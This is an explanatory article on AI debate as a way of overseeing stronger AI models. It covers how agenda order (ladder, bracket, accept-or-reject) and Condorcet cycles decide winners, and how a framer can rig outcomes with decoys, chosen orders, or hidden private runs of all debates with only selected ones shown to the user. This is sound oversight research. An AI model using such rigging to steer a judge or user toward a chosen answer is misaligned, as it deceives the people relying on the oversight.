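# How the order of pairings can decide the winner when AI debates choose among many answers

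## Turning a question with many answers into two-sided debates

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who use them. Two AI advocates argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks an answer. The judge can be a person, a panel or a weaker AI model.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate to address a problem with training AI systems on human ratings of their output. This training works for a simulated robot learning to do a backflip, because people can recognise a good backflip even if they couldn't program one. It fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person rating it to spot. In a debate, a second AI might point out the flaw and the first might reply, and so on until the disagreement narrows to something the person can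 check.

Both advocates see the question, state their answers, and take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then names a winner, and one advocate's gain is the other's loss. Whether this leads to the truth depends on what the three authors call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, an advocate who cares only about winning does best by being honest. They treat the claim as something to test in each setting. They compare the hoped-for effect to the board game Go, in which a novice cannot tell whether a master's move is good but can count the score once two masters have finished the game.

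### Finding the best holiday in one debate

"Where should I go on vacation?" has hundreds of possible answers, but Irving and his co-authors use it to show that a two-sided debate can still handle such a question. Alice, who goes first, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. The debaters do not have to compare every destination. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

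Now suppose that the judge can rank any two destinations. If Alice opens with anything less than the best one, Bob names a better one and wins, so a perfect player in her position will open with the best. Formally, Alice needs an answer x that the judge ranks at least as high as every answer y that Bob could name. The advocates search through hundreds of places while preparing, and the judge has to compare only two, so two steps are enough however long the list grows. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones for an AI to answer, and in which the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

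The argument assumes ideal play, in which Alice can find the best destination and Bob can find a better reply whenever one exists. If Bob overlooks Hawaii, Alice may win with a mediocre opening. Irving and his co-authors accept that no practical system will play perfectly, but they hope that nearly perfect play will be close enough.

It also needs a judge who can rank any two destinations. Alaska and Bali may be too unlike each other to compare, and the proposal allows an advocate to argue this. The judge's comparisons must also fit into a single order. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, the preferences form a cycle. Alice then has no best destination to name, because Bob can always answer with one the judge prefers.

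The one experiment in the 2018 paper comes close to these ideal conditions. Two players see a handwritten digit that the judge, a small image classifier, cannot see. Each commits to a label, one honestly and the other falsely, and they take turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The liar played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and needed to win only one. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won all nine games on 88.9% of the images. The same classifier got 59.4% right when shown six random pixels. The players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move, so their play was close to ideal, which isn't guaranteed for advocates that argue in ordinary language.

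### Why experiments offer two answers

Researchers who later studied debate with language models mostly avoided the many-answer problem by cutting each question to two answers beforehand. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used multiple-choice questions about long stories that the judge could not read, and kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without help, while AI judges reached 76% and 48%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and cut its multiple-choice questions to the correct option and a randomly chosen wrong one. Theorists also tend to work with two sides. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett,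 2025), an uninformed politician hears two economists, each arguing for one of two courses of action.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, describes cutting four-option reading questions down to two options and says the effect on the results is unclear. With four options, the judge would read four arguments and so would probably learn more about the hidden passage. The note's guess is that judges would score worse overall with four options but gain more compared with some of the baselines.

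Another difference is that the original proposal by Irving and his co-authors let the advocates choose their own answers, even the same answer, so finding good candidates was part of the game. When experimenters assign the answers, they take over that job, and debating against a tempting wrong answer is quite a different test from debating against a random one. In both experimental designs, somebody who knew the truth also made sure that it was one of the two answers, which nobody can do outside the laboratory.

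The best current evidence on non-expert judges also comes from two-sided debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people, recruited online and split among five experimental conditions. The study covered ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, with ten narrower points under each. For every point, the team wrote one true statement and one false one. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s had constrained an existing market or had dealt only with exploratory research. Participants picked a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The team balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

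With a single judge and a single debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements with no opponent, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. This is modest support for debate. Only about a fifth of the 507 people took part in the single-debate condition. Their accuracy began below chance, and after the debate they still chose the false statement roughly four times in ten. Panels may do better, since accuracy went from 43.1% to 62.5% when people's judgments were combined by majority vote.

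Debate had no consistent effect on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to under 48%. Carro and colleagues suspect that many of the AI judges already knew the facts and had little to learn from the advocates. They also acknowledge as weaknesses that they wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each field check them, and that the questions required specialised knowledge more than long chains of reasoning.

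### Ladder, bracket, and accept or reject

Each of these language-model experiments ended with a single verdict on two answers. Questions outside the laboratory usually have more than two candidate answers, and some working systems already handle such questions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a Google system that ranks many research hypotheses in a tournament and compares the leading ones through debates of several turns. A designer who does not want to rely on Alice to find the best opening can list the candidates and have them debated two at a time. This requires an agenda, a full plan of which answers are paired and in what order. Three kinds of agenda are common, and parliaments use two of them to choose between versions of a bill.

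In a ladder, the first two answers on a list meet in a debate, the winner meets the third answer, and the winner of that debate meets the fourth.

```
A ──┐
    ├── winner ──┐
B ──┘            ├── winner ──┐
C ───────────────┘            ├── final answer
D ────────────────────────────┘
```

Voting theorists call this the amendment procedure. According to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015), the United States Congress and the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland use this procedure.

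A bracket is the knockout tournament familiar from sport. The answers pair off, the losers drop out, and the winners pair off again.

```
A ──┐
    ├── winner ──┐
B ──┘            │
                 ├── final answer
C ──┐            │
    ├── winner ──┘
D ──┘
```

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a bracket to choose among AI outputs, though without debate. A language model writes n solutions to a problem, and n − 1 matches reduce them to one. In each match, several AI verifiers each compare the two solutions on a different aspect, such as logical soundness, and the solution with more votes advances. The paper notes that the outcome of such a tournament depends on the seeding, or where each solution starts in the bracket.

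In the remaining method, the judge accepts or rejects the answers one at a time and stops after accepting one.

```
A ── accept ──> A is the final answer
│
reject
│
B ── accept ──> B is the final answer
│
reject
│
C ── accept ──> C is the final answer
│
reject
│
└─────────────> D is the final answer
```

Parliaments in Germany, France, Spain and many other European countries use this method, called the successive procedure. There, a majority accepts a proposal only if it prefers that proposal to everything later on the list. AI researchers tend to ask the judge a simpler question, whether the answer is correct, and the second advocate becomes a critic who looks for faults in it.

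Much of the newest work on debate has a judge rule on one proposed answer at a time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, and a critic agreed or disagreed before a weaker AI judge ruled. The critic improved the judge's rulings for three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a similar contest to train a model on mathematics. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and the judge remained a reliable guide to correctness for much longer. If either contest were repeated down a list of rival answers, it would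 become an accept-or-reject agenda.

The choice of method can change the winner even when the judges' opinions stay the same. Bredereck's team give a small example that can be read as three judges ranking three answers. The first judge ranks them A, B, C, the second B, A, C, and the third C, A, B. A beats both B and C by two votes to one, so it wins on a ladder whatever the order. Suppose the panel instead uses the parliamentary accept-or-reject rule and votes on A first. Only one judge prefers A to both of the others, so the panel rejects it. B then beats C and wins, although two of the three judges prefer A to B. Under this rule, an answer that beats all the others is certain to win only if it is one of the last two in the order.

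If the judge is asking whether an answer is correct, or good enough, the order instead favors answers near the start of the list. When two answers would both pass, the earlier one wins and the later one is never considered. The 2025 paper *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* cites a general result about the parliamentary rules. Given the same voters, any answer that can win a ladder under some order can also win by accept or reject under some order.

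### What the framer chooses

The framer is the person or system that lists the candidate answers, pairs them for debate and sets the order of the debates. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model AI debate mathematically and count the question and the permitted answers among the things a designer controls. They note that the designer, the person who asks the question and the judge may be three different people or the same person.

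The framer first decides which answers to list. An answer missing from the list cannot win, however good it is and however well the advocates argue. The experiments with two options show how much the choice of rivals can matter, since a true answer may do well against a random rival and badly against a tempting one.

The framer then decides which answers debate each other. Four answers make six possible pairs, but a ladder or a bracket has only three debates, so half of the pairs are never judged. In a bracket of four, the framer chooses only the first-round pairings. There are three ways to do this because A can start against B, C or D, which leaves the other two answers to debate each other. If the number of answers is not a power of two, the framer also decides which answers skip the first round.

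On a ladder, the order of the answers determines the pairings. Four answers allow twelve different ladders, since swapping the first two changes nothing. To win overall, either of the first two answers must win three debates, the third must win two, and the last only one. In a bracket of four, every answer must win two. With accept or reject, the order determines which answers are debated at all. The order of speeches within a debate is a separate matter that experimenters know how to handle. Khan and colleagues, for example, had their AI judges rule on every debate twice, with the advocates' places swapped.

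The order can come from a routine procedure rather than from a person with a favourite answer. Bredereck and colleagues report that in parliaments it may depend on the speaker or the government, on when members submitted their proposals, or on a convention that puts the most extreme proposal first and the status quo last. A program that runs debates over a list of AI answers also has to take them in some order, even if it is only the order in which the model wrote them.

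## Cycles, and when the order of debates matters

A program can take AI answers in the order a model wrote them without doing harm if every other order would produce the same winner. Whether the order matters depends on which answer wins each pairing. Assume for now that no debate ends in a tie and that the same answer wins whenever two given answers meet, regardless of earlier debates. A panel with an odd number of judges meets these assumptions if each judge ranks all the answers without ties and always votes for the higher-ranked of the two.

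Verdicts are transitive if, whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. If verdicts are transitive, the answers can be ranked from best to worst. A cycle, like the one among Alaska, Bali and Hawaii, makes such a ranking impossible. Cycles can also include four or more answers, each beating the next and the last beating the first. As Miller (2015) notes in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, a guide to voting theory, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking the answers three at a time is enough to tell whether there are any cycles.

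A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer one against one. A list can have only one, since two of them would each have to beat the other. When verdicts are transitive, the top-ranked answer is the Condorcet winner. A list without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. Every answer on such a list loses to at least one other, so we can start at any answer, move to one that beats it, and repeat. Because the list is finite, we eventually return to an answer we have already visited, which completes a cycle.

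The top cycle extends the idea to lists without a Condorcet winner. It is the smallest non-empty set of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. Otherwise the top cycle has at least three members and can include the whole list.

### Why a Condorcet winner survives any order

On a ladder or in a bracket, every order gives the same winner exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. The proof has two halves.

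Suppose first that some answer W beats all the others. W then wins every debate it enters, whether in a ladder or a bracket. Since an answer leaves only by losing, W is the final answer whatever the order.

If no answer beats all the others, then no answer wins under every order. Let V be the winner under any given order. Since V is not a Condorcet winner, some other answer U beats it. If the order is changed so that U and V meet in their first debate, V drops out and a different answer wins.

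The proof does not cover the accept-or-reject method that parliaments use, in which a panel can reject a Condorcet winner that comes up too early.

The first half of the proof relies only on the debates in which W takes part. Ten answers make 45 possible pairs, and W appears in nine of them. The other 36 verdicts can fall out in any way at all, cycles included. One of Miller's examples shows this with three judges and four answers, here labelled T, P, Q and R:

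| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | P | T | Q | R |
| Judge 2 | Q | T | R | P |
| Judge 3 | R | T | P | Q |

T is nobody's first choice, yet it beats each of its rivals by two votes to one. The rivals form a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. On the ladder P, Q, R, T, the last debate is between R and T. On the ladder Q, R, P, T, it is between P and T. T wins both times, and the order changes only which rival it beats last. Losing the final debate therefore does not show that an answer is second-best.

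This result is reassuring for anyone who wants to use debate to find the truth, because a true answer that beats every rival wins in any order, however confused the judges may be about the false answers. But the condition is demanding. If the true answer would lose to even one rival, some order pairs the two in their first debate and eliminates the true answer.

Similarly, once a member of the top cycle has entered a ladder or bracket, only another member can knock it out, so the final answer always comes from the top cycle. Miller points out that on a ladder, the answers outside the top cycle don't affect which member wins. So a framer gains nothing by padding the ladder with weak answers, as long as the verdicts stay fixed.

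### Path independence

Economists have studied the same question in a more general form. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, examined choices from finite sets and asked what it takes for the result not to depend on the route. The condition is

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

S and T are any two groups of answers, S ∪ T is the list that combines them, and C(S) is the choice from group S. (C stands for "choice" here, not for an answer.) The left side is the choice from the whole list at once. The right side is the choice between the winners of the two groups. Path independence holds if the two sides are equal for every S and T. A bracket of four divides the list into two pairs. A ladder splits off the last answer on the list, then the one before it, and so on.

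A cycle makes the condition impossible to meet. For example, A may beat B, while B beats C and C beats A. If we put A and B in one group and C in another, A wins the first group and then loses to C, so the choice is C. If we instead put A in one group and B and C in another, B wins the second group and then loses to A, so the choice is A. The condition requires both results to equal the choice from the full list, which is impossible because they differ.

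Plott's condition is stricter than the one in the proof above, because it must also hold for lists that leave out the Condorcet winner. With a single choice from each list and no ties, that requires verdicts that are transitive throughout, with no cycle even among the losers. A Condorcet winner fixes the choice from the full list but not from every shorter one, which matters if the framer also decides which answers to include. If the framer in Miller's example leaves out T, the cycle among P, Q and R is no longer harmless, and whichever of the three sits out the first debate wins.

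### Four answers in a cycle

Another of Miller's examples, with the answers relabelled, shows how badly things can go when there is no Condorcet winner. Three judges rank four answers:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Judge 2 | B | D | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B | D |

The majority decides each debate. The rows below give the result for each answer against each opponent.

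| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | wins 2–1 | loses 1–2 | wins 2–1 |
| B | loses 1–2 | – | wins 2–1 | wins 3–0 |
| C | wins 2–1 | loses 1–2 | – | loses 1–2 |
| D | loses 1–2 | loses 0–3 | wins 2–1 | – |

A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A. This cycle includes every answer, so the top cycle is the whole list. D looks like the weakest answer because it beats only C and all three judges think it is worse than B.

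Now put the answers on a ladder in the order B, A, C, D.

```
B ──┐
    ├── A ──┐
A ──┘       ├── C ──┐
C ──────────┘       ├── D is the final answer
D ──────────────────┘
```

A beats B with the votes of judges 1 and 3, C beats A with the votes of judges 2 and 3, and D beats C with the votes of judges 1 and 2. D is the final answer, although every judge prefers B to D. Every judge votes according to their own ranking, but a different majority decides each debate. B is eliminated before D enters, so the judges never vote between B and D, the only pair that all three rank the same way.

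If D moves to the front and the others stay in the same order, the ladder becomes D, B, A, C. B beats D, A beats B, and C beats A, so C wins. Other orders make A or B the winner.

A reader of the first ladder's transcripts would see nothing wrong. The three verdicts, A over B, C over A and D over C, fit the ranking D, C, A, B. That ranking implies that D would beat A and B, and that C would beat B, but all three of those debates would go the other way. Miller points out that a ladder can never expose a cycle, because it skips too many of the pairs. It can confirm a Condorcet winner only if that answer is in the first debate and wins every round.

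### One judge with three criteria

A single judge can also produce the verdicts in the table above. Suppose the judge hears debates about four schemes to reduce flooding in a town, and decides each debate for the scheme that is better on at least two out of cost, speed and effectiveness. From best to worst, the schemes rank A, B, D, C on cost; B, D, C, A on speed; and C, A, B, D on effectiveness. On the ladder B, A, C, D, the judge ends up choosing D, although B is cheaper, faster and more effective.

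Counting criteria in this way is natural when they are hard to weigh against each other. The aspect-wise tournament for AI outputs, which compares solutions without a debate, also decides each match by counting votes on separate aspects, so its verdicts could cycle for the same reason. A judge who gave each scheme one overall score and always chose the higher-scoring one would never produce a cycle, because the scores can be ranked in a single order.

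A theorem that the mathematician David McGarvey published in 1953, cited by Miller, shows that majority votes can produce any pattern of verdicts without ties, including any kind of cycle, even when every judge has a perfectly consistent ranking. The proof builds the group two judges at a time. For each pair in which X must beat Y, it adds one judge who ranks X first, Y second and the rest in some order, and another who ranks the rest first in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. These two judges agree that X is better than Y and disagree about every other pair, so their votes cancel out everywhere else. This method needs twelve judges for four answers, although the example above uses only three.

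### Condorcet and Black

The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published an essay on probability and majority decisions in 1785. Barnett translates the relevant passages in *The French Connection*. Condorcet imagined 60 voters, of whom 23 put candidate A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. He then varied how they ranked their other two candidates. In one version, C beats A by 37 votes to 23 and B by 41 to 19, so the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes is what we now call the Condorcet winner. In another, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18 and C beats A by 35 to 25, which is a cycle. The first choices are the same in both versions, so we can't tell from them whether the verdicts cycle.

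Condorcet's view of voting suits debate rather well. As Barnett explains, Condorcet treated "B is better than A" as a claim that is either true or false, and each vote as a fallible judgment about it. He called cycles "contradictory systems" and took them as a sign that the voters were uncertain.

That reading fits questions of fact. Every answer in a cycle loses to another member of it, so if the correct answer is in the cycle, the judges would get at least one of its debates wrong. The reading fits less well when the judges want different things from a holiday or a flood scheme, because a cycle can then arise without anyone making a mistake.

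The economist Duncan Black took up the problem in the 1940s. In the preface to *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, first published in 1958, Black (1987) recalls that he did not know the theory had a history when he first tried to publish. He started from the ladder, which he called "ordinary committee procedure". According to Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, he was looking for the motion that could defeat every other by a simple majority, and he showed that there is at most one and may be none. He thought the absence of such a motion was "by no means exceptional", but his argument could not settle how often real verdicts cycle.

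Black also identified a situation in which cycles cannot occur. Suppose the five members of a committee choosing a school-leaving age favor 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18, and each likes the other ages less the further they are from that favorite in either direction. Then 16 beats any lower age, because the members who favor 16, 17 and 18 all prefer it, and it beats any higher age, because those who favor 14, 15 and 16 do. The middle member's favorite is therefore the Condorcet winner, and it wins whatever the order of voting. Debates about a date, a price or a probability may well work the same way, with each judge leaning towards some figure and trusting others less the further they are from it. A Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed when the answers differ in two or more respects at once, as the flood schemes do.

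## What a framer can achieve by choosing the order

If a list of answers has no Condorcet winner, the order of the debates decides which answer wins a ladder or a bracket. How much choice this gives the framer depends on the type of agenda. To find the limits, suppose that the framer knows in advance how a debate between any two answers would end, and that the judges decide each debate on its merits, without considering which later debates their verdict will lead to.

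### Running a chain of wins backwards

An answer outside the top cycle cannot win a ladder under any order. Miller (1977) proved in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* that a framer can make any answer in the top cycle win by choosing a suitable order.

Bredereck and colleagues give a method for finding that order. The framer looks for a chain that starts with the favourite and includes every member of the top cycle, with each answer beating the next. The framer then puts the chain on the ladder in reverse, so that the favourite comes last. Each newcomer beats the answer that has just won, and the favourite wins the final debate. Answers from outside the top cycle can go anywhere, because they lose to any member they meet.

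In the example with four answers, A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. A framer who wants D to win uses the chain D beats C, C beats A, and A beats B. Reversing this chain gives the order B, A, C, D, which is the ladder that D won earlier.

Such a chain always exists. Suppose no chain of wins starting from the favourite reached certain members of the top cycle. Each of those members would have to beat every answer that the chains do reach, since a loss would bring it within reach. They would then form a smaller set that beats everything outside it, which is impossible because the top cycle is the smallest such set. So chains from the favourite reach every member, and a 1966 theorem by Harary and Moser guarantees a single chain that passes through each of them once. The work of finding it grows roughly with the cube of the number of answers, so a computer can do it easily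 even for a hundred answers.

The example has twelve distinct ladders, and the table gives the winner of each.

| First debate | Remaining answers and winner | Same answers in the other order |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | C, then D: D wins | D, then C: C wins |
| A against C | B, then D: B wins | D, then B: B wins |
| A against D | B, then C: C wins | C, then B: B wins |
| B against C | A, then D: A wins | D, then A: A wins |
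| B against D | A, then C: C wins | C, then A: A wins |
| C against D | A, then B: A wins | B, then A: A wins |

A wins five of the twelve ladders, B three, C three and D one. The winner enters last on nine of them and third on the other three. It is never in the first debate, because an answer that starts there must beat all the others to win, and there is no such Condorcet winner here. A framer who knows the verdicts can always choose the one ladder that D wins, which a random draw would pick one time in twelve.

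Such opportunities may be uncommon in practice. Bredereck and colleagues tested their methods on real-world preference data and found that a framer could rarely change the result.

### Adding a decoy

A framer who also writes the list can add a decoy, an answer that knocks out a rival and then loses. In the example, A beats both B and D, so without C on the list, A wins whatever the order. With C on the list, the framer can choose an order in which C knocks out A and then loses to D, and D wins.

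The method works for any list with a Condorcet winner, provided the framer can find a decoy that beats the Condorcet winner and loses to the framer's favourite. The framer puts the rest of the list first on the ladder, then the Condorcet winner, the decoy and the favourite. The Condorcet winner beats whichever answer has survived so far, the decoy beats the Condorcet winner, and the favourite beats the decoy. The favourite wins even if it would lose to every answer except the decoy.

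A decoy does not have to be a good answer overall. C is the most expensive of the four flood schemes, but it wins its debate with A by two criteria to one because it is quicker and more effective. A framer who wants A to win would leave C off the list, and anyone who saw only the other three schemes would have no reason to suspect that the order had ever mattered.

Which outcomes a framer can bring about depends on the available decoys. The political scientist Richard McKelvey analysed an extreme case in 1976. If options can vary continuously in two or more respects and the framer can freely add new ones, the framer can lead a majority to almost any outcome.

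### Why a bracket is harder to rig

The same four answers allow only three brackets.

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, C against D | A against D | A |
| A against C, B against D | C against B | B |
| A against D, B against C | A against B | A |

Of the three possible brackets for the four answers, A wins two and B wins one. C and D cannot win any because a bracket of four takes two wins and each of them beats only one rival. In general, if the number of answers n is a power of two, the winner of a bracket has to beat log₂ n others, which is three for eight answers and four for sixteen. The last answer on a ladder needs to beat only one. Since the winner of a bracket also comes from the top cycle, any answer that a framer can get through a bracket could also win a ladder.

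A framer may be unable to make the favourite win even if it beats enough other answers. *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with eight answers. The favourite, F, beats X1, X2 and X3 and loses to Y1, Y2, Y3 and Y4. Within each group, the lower-numbered answer wins. X1 also beats Y3 and Y4, X2 beats Y2, and X3 beats Y1, but the Ys win all their other debates with the Xs.

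F needs three wins, so it has to meet all three Xs. Two of them must be in F's half of the bracket, along with one Y, which leaves one X and three Ys in the other half. For F to win the final, that X has to win its half by beating two Ys. X2 and X3 can each beat only one. X1 can beat two, but any three Ys include Y1 or Y2, and the lowest-numbered of the three beats X1 and the other two Ys. That Y therefore reaches the final and beats F. No bracket lets F win, even though every answer that beats F loses to an answer that F beats.

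A ladder gives F an easy win. If the Ys go first, Y1 wins among them. Y1 then beats X1 and X2 but loses to X3, and F enters last and beats X3.

### The tournament fixing problem

Computer scientists call the framer's task the tournament fixing problem. They ask whether some bracket makes a chosen player win, given the result of every possible match. Most of them have sport or elections in mind, and their theorems do not involve debate, but the theorems also apply to any set of answers where the verdict on each pair is fixed.

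Deciding whether some bracket lets the favourite win is NP-complete. A proposed bracket can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds a winning one quickly in every case, and such a method would also solve a large class of other problems that researchers believe to be intractable. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament*, credit the proof to a 2014 paper by Aziz and co-authors. The proof turns a logical formula into a tournament that the favourite can win exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. In these tournaments, the favourite beats only log₂ n others, the minimum needed to win.

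Stronger favourites are much easier to help. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2018) collects and extends conditions that guarantee the favourite a winning bracket. Many of them concern a "king", an answer that, for every rival, beats either that rival or something that beats it. A king that beats at least n/2 of the n answers can always win some bracket.

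An answer with the most wins always meets this condition. It has at least the average number of wins, (n − 1)/2, which is not a whole number when n is even, so it must beat at least n/2 others. It is also a king, because any rival that beat both it and everything it beats would have more wins. In the example, A and B share the lead with two wins each, and they are the two answers that can win a bracket.

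Kim and colleagues also prove a result for weaker kings. It applies if the answers that beat the favourite can be sorted into three groups, some of which may be empty:

- a group with fewer members than the set of answers that the favourite beats;
- a group whose members each lose to at least log₂ n of the answers that the favourite beats;
- a group whose members each win no more debates in total than the favourite does.

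The framer then builds the bracket one round at a time. In each round, the framer pairs the favourite with an answer it beats and uses the other answers the favourite beats to knock out as many of its dangerous rivals as possible. The proof shows that the survivors can be sorted in the same way, so the framer can repeat the procedure until only the favourite is left.

More recently, Wang and colleagues showed that a framer can efficiently find a winning order, if one exists, when the favourite beats only a few answers or when only a few beat it. A favourite that beats four others can win at most four debates, so it cannot win a bracket of more than sixteen answers, and the framer can search the possible orders for any bracket of sixteen or fewer. If fewer than log₂ n of the n answers beat the favourite and it can win at all, some winning bracket removes at least one of those answers in every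 round until none is left, which narrows the search.

Other kinds of orderliness don't help the framer as much. Liu and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard even when ignoring a single verdict would take the favourite out of every cycle. It also remains NP-hard when there are no cycles among the answers that beat the favourite and none among those it beats. In the second case, though, the framer can quickly find a winning bracket for a favourite that is a king if every answer that beats it wins fewer than twice as many debates as the favourite does.

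### A little noise and a long list

Kim and colleagues also modeled debates in which the answers have a true order of quality, but the worse answer in each pair wins with a small probability p, independently of the other pairs. They proved that if p is at least 64 ln n / n and n is large enough, then with high probability every answer, including the worst, can win some bracket, and the framer can find such a bracket for each answer efficiently.

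For a list of about a million answers, this requires an upset in fewer than one debate in a thousand. If a judge's errors on such a list were independent, even an accurate judge would give little protection against a framer who knew where the errors were.

The theorem does not apply to short lists. With eight answers, its formula gives a value above 16, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The worst of eight answers must beat three others to win any bracket. If each debate has a one in ten chance of an upset, it beats at least three of the others only about 2.6% of the time. A short bracket with a fairly accurate judge is therefore quite hard to rig for the worst answer, but much easier to rig for one near the top.

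### Why hardness is little protection

Tournament fixing is difficult because of how the work grows as lists get longer. Blažej, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *On Controlling Knockout Tournaments Without Perfect Information*, give the number of distinct brackets for n answers as n!/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 315 for eight answers. Each bracket has seven debates, so a program that tries them all looks up 2,205 verdicts, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

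Sixteen answers allow more than 638 million brackets, but the framer can avoid trying them all by working out which answers can win each possible group of two, then of four, then of eight, reusing the earlier results each time. For n answers, the number of steps in the best general methods that Wang and colleagues cite grows roughly as 2ⁿ, and 2¹⁶ is only 65,536. Exhaustive search is impractical for hundreds of answers, but many of the stronger answers still meet the conditions that guarantee a winning bracket.

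The framer mainly needs to know the verdicts. Eight answers form 28 pairs, four times the number of debates in a bracket. With human judges, finding out all 28 verdicts in advance would be slow and hard to hide. When the advocates and the judge are AI models that the framer can run privately, it may cost very little. The framer could hold all 28 debates, choose a bracket, and show the user only the seven debates in it.

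### When the framer can only guess the verdicts

A framer without that access has to rely on forecasts, but can sometimes choose an order that avoids the debates that are hard to predict. Suppose a framer wants A to win the bracket of four but cannot predict the verdict between C and D. If the bracket starts with A against B and C against D, a win for C puts it in the final, where it beats A. If the bracket starts with A against D and B against C, then C never meets D, and A beats B in the final.

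Blažej and colleagues studied the general version, in which the framer has a probability for each verdict and wants a bracket that gives the favourite at least a target chance of winning. They first solved the problem of finding one bracket that makes the favourite win under each of several complete sets of verdicts. Three uncertain pairs produce eight such sets, because each pair can go either way. That solution led to an efficient method for cases where few pairs are uncertain and reversing a few of the certain verdicts would remove all cycles among them.

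With eight answers, brute force works here too. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the favourite F wins a given bracket is

P(F wins its half) × Σ P(y wins the other half) × P(F beats y)

where the sum runs over every answer y in the other half. The same rule gives the chances within each half, so a program can calculate them for all 315 brackets and choose the best. The result is only as good as the forecasts.

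A framer who is uncertain how debates will turn out can also choose each one after hearing the last verdict. *Robust Value Maximization in Challenge the Champ Tournaments with Probabilistic Outcomes* (Bhaskar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for sports ladders. The organiser wants popular players to win as many matches as possible, however the uncertain matches turn out, and does not care who wins overall. An efficient method that adapts the order as results come in always secures at least half of the best total that anyone could guarantee. If the organiser has to fix the order in advance, no efficient method can secure any constant share of the best total in every case, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently.

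These numbers do not apply to getting one favourite through a ladder, which is a different goal. But a framer who can revise the order along the way can still choose to follow a fixed one, so they have at least as much power as a framer who must announce the order in advance.

### Accept or reject

Under the parliamentary accept-or-reject rule, an answer needs a majority that prefers it to everything later on the list, so Bredereck and colleagues build the framer's order from the back. The framer puts the favourite last, then places in front of it any answer that would not win a majority against everything already placed, and repeats this step until the list is complete. If at some point every remaining answer would win such a majority, no order can make the favourite win.

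With the three judges from the example, a framer who wants D to win can put the answers in the order B, A, C, D. The panel rejects B because only the second judge prefers it to all the others. It then rejects A because only the first judge prefers it to both C and D. D wins the final vote because two of the judges prefer it to C. Swapping the last two answers makes no difference, so there are twelve distinct agendas, as there are for ladders. The last row of this table gives the results for all twelve.

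| Type of agenda | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder (12) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bracket (3) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept or reject, parliamentary rule (12) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The framer can already make any of the four answers win on a ladder here, so the parliamentary rule of accept or reject gives no more choice. When there is a Condorcet winner, a framer may be able to stop it from winning under the parliamentary rule, but not on a ladder.

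Suppose the judge rules only on whether each answer is correct, as in the experiments with critics, and would rule the same way wherever the answer came on the list. If exactly one answer would pass, it wins in any order. If several would pass, the earliest of them wins, so the framer can choose among them. If none would pass, the last answer wins by default, so the framer can make any answer win by listing it last. A very strict judge can therefore give the framer complete control, unless the system is allowed to finish without an answer.

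### Changing the required majority

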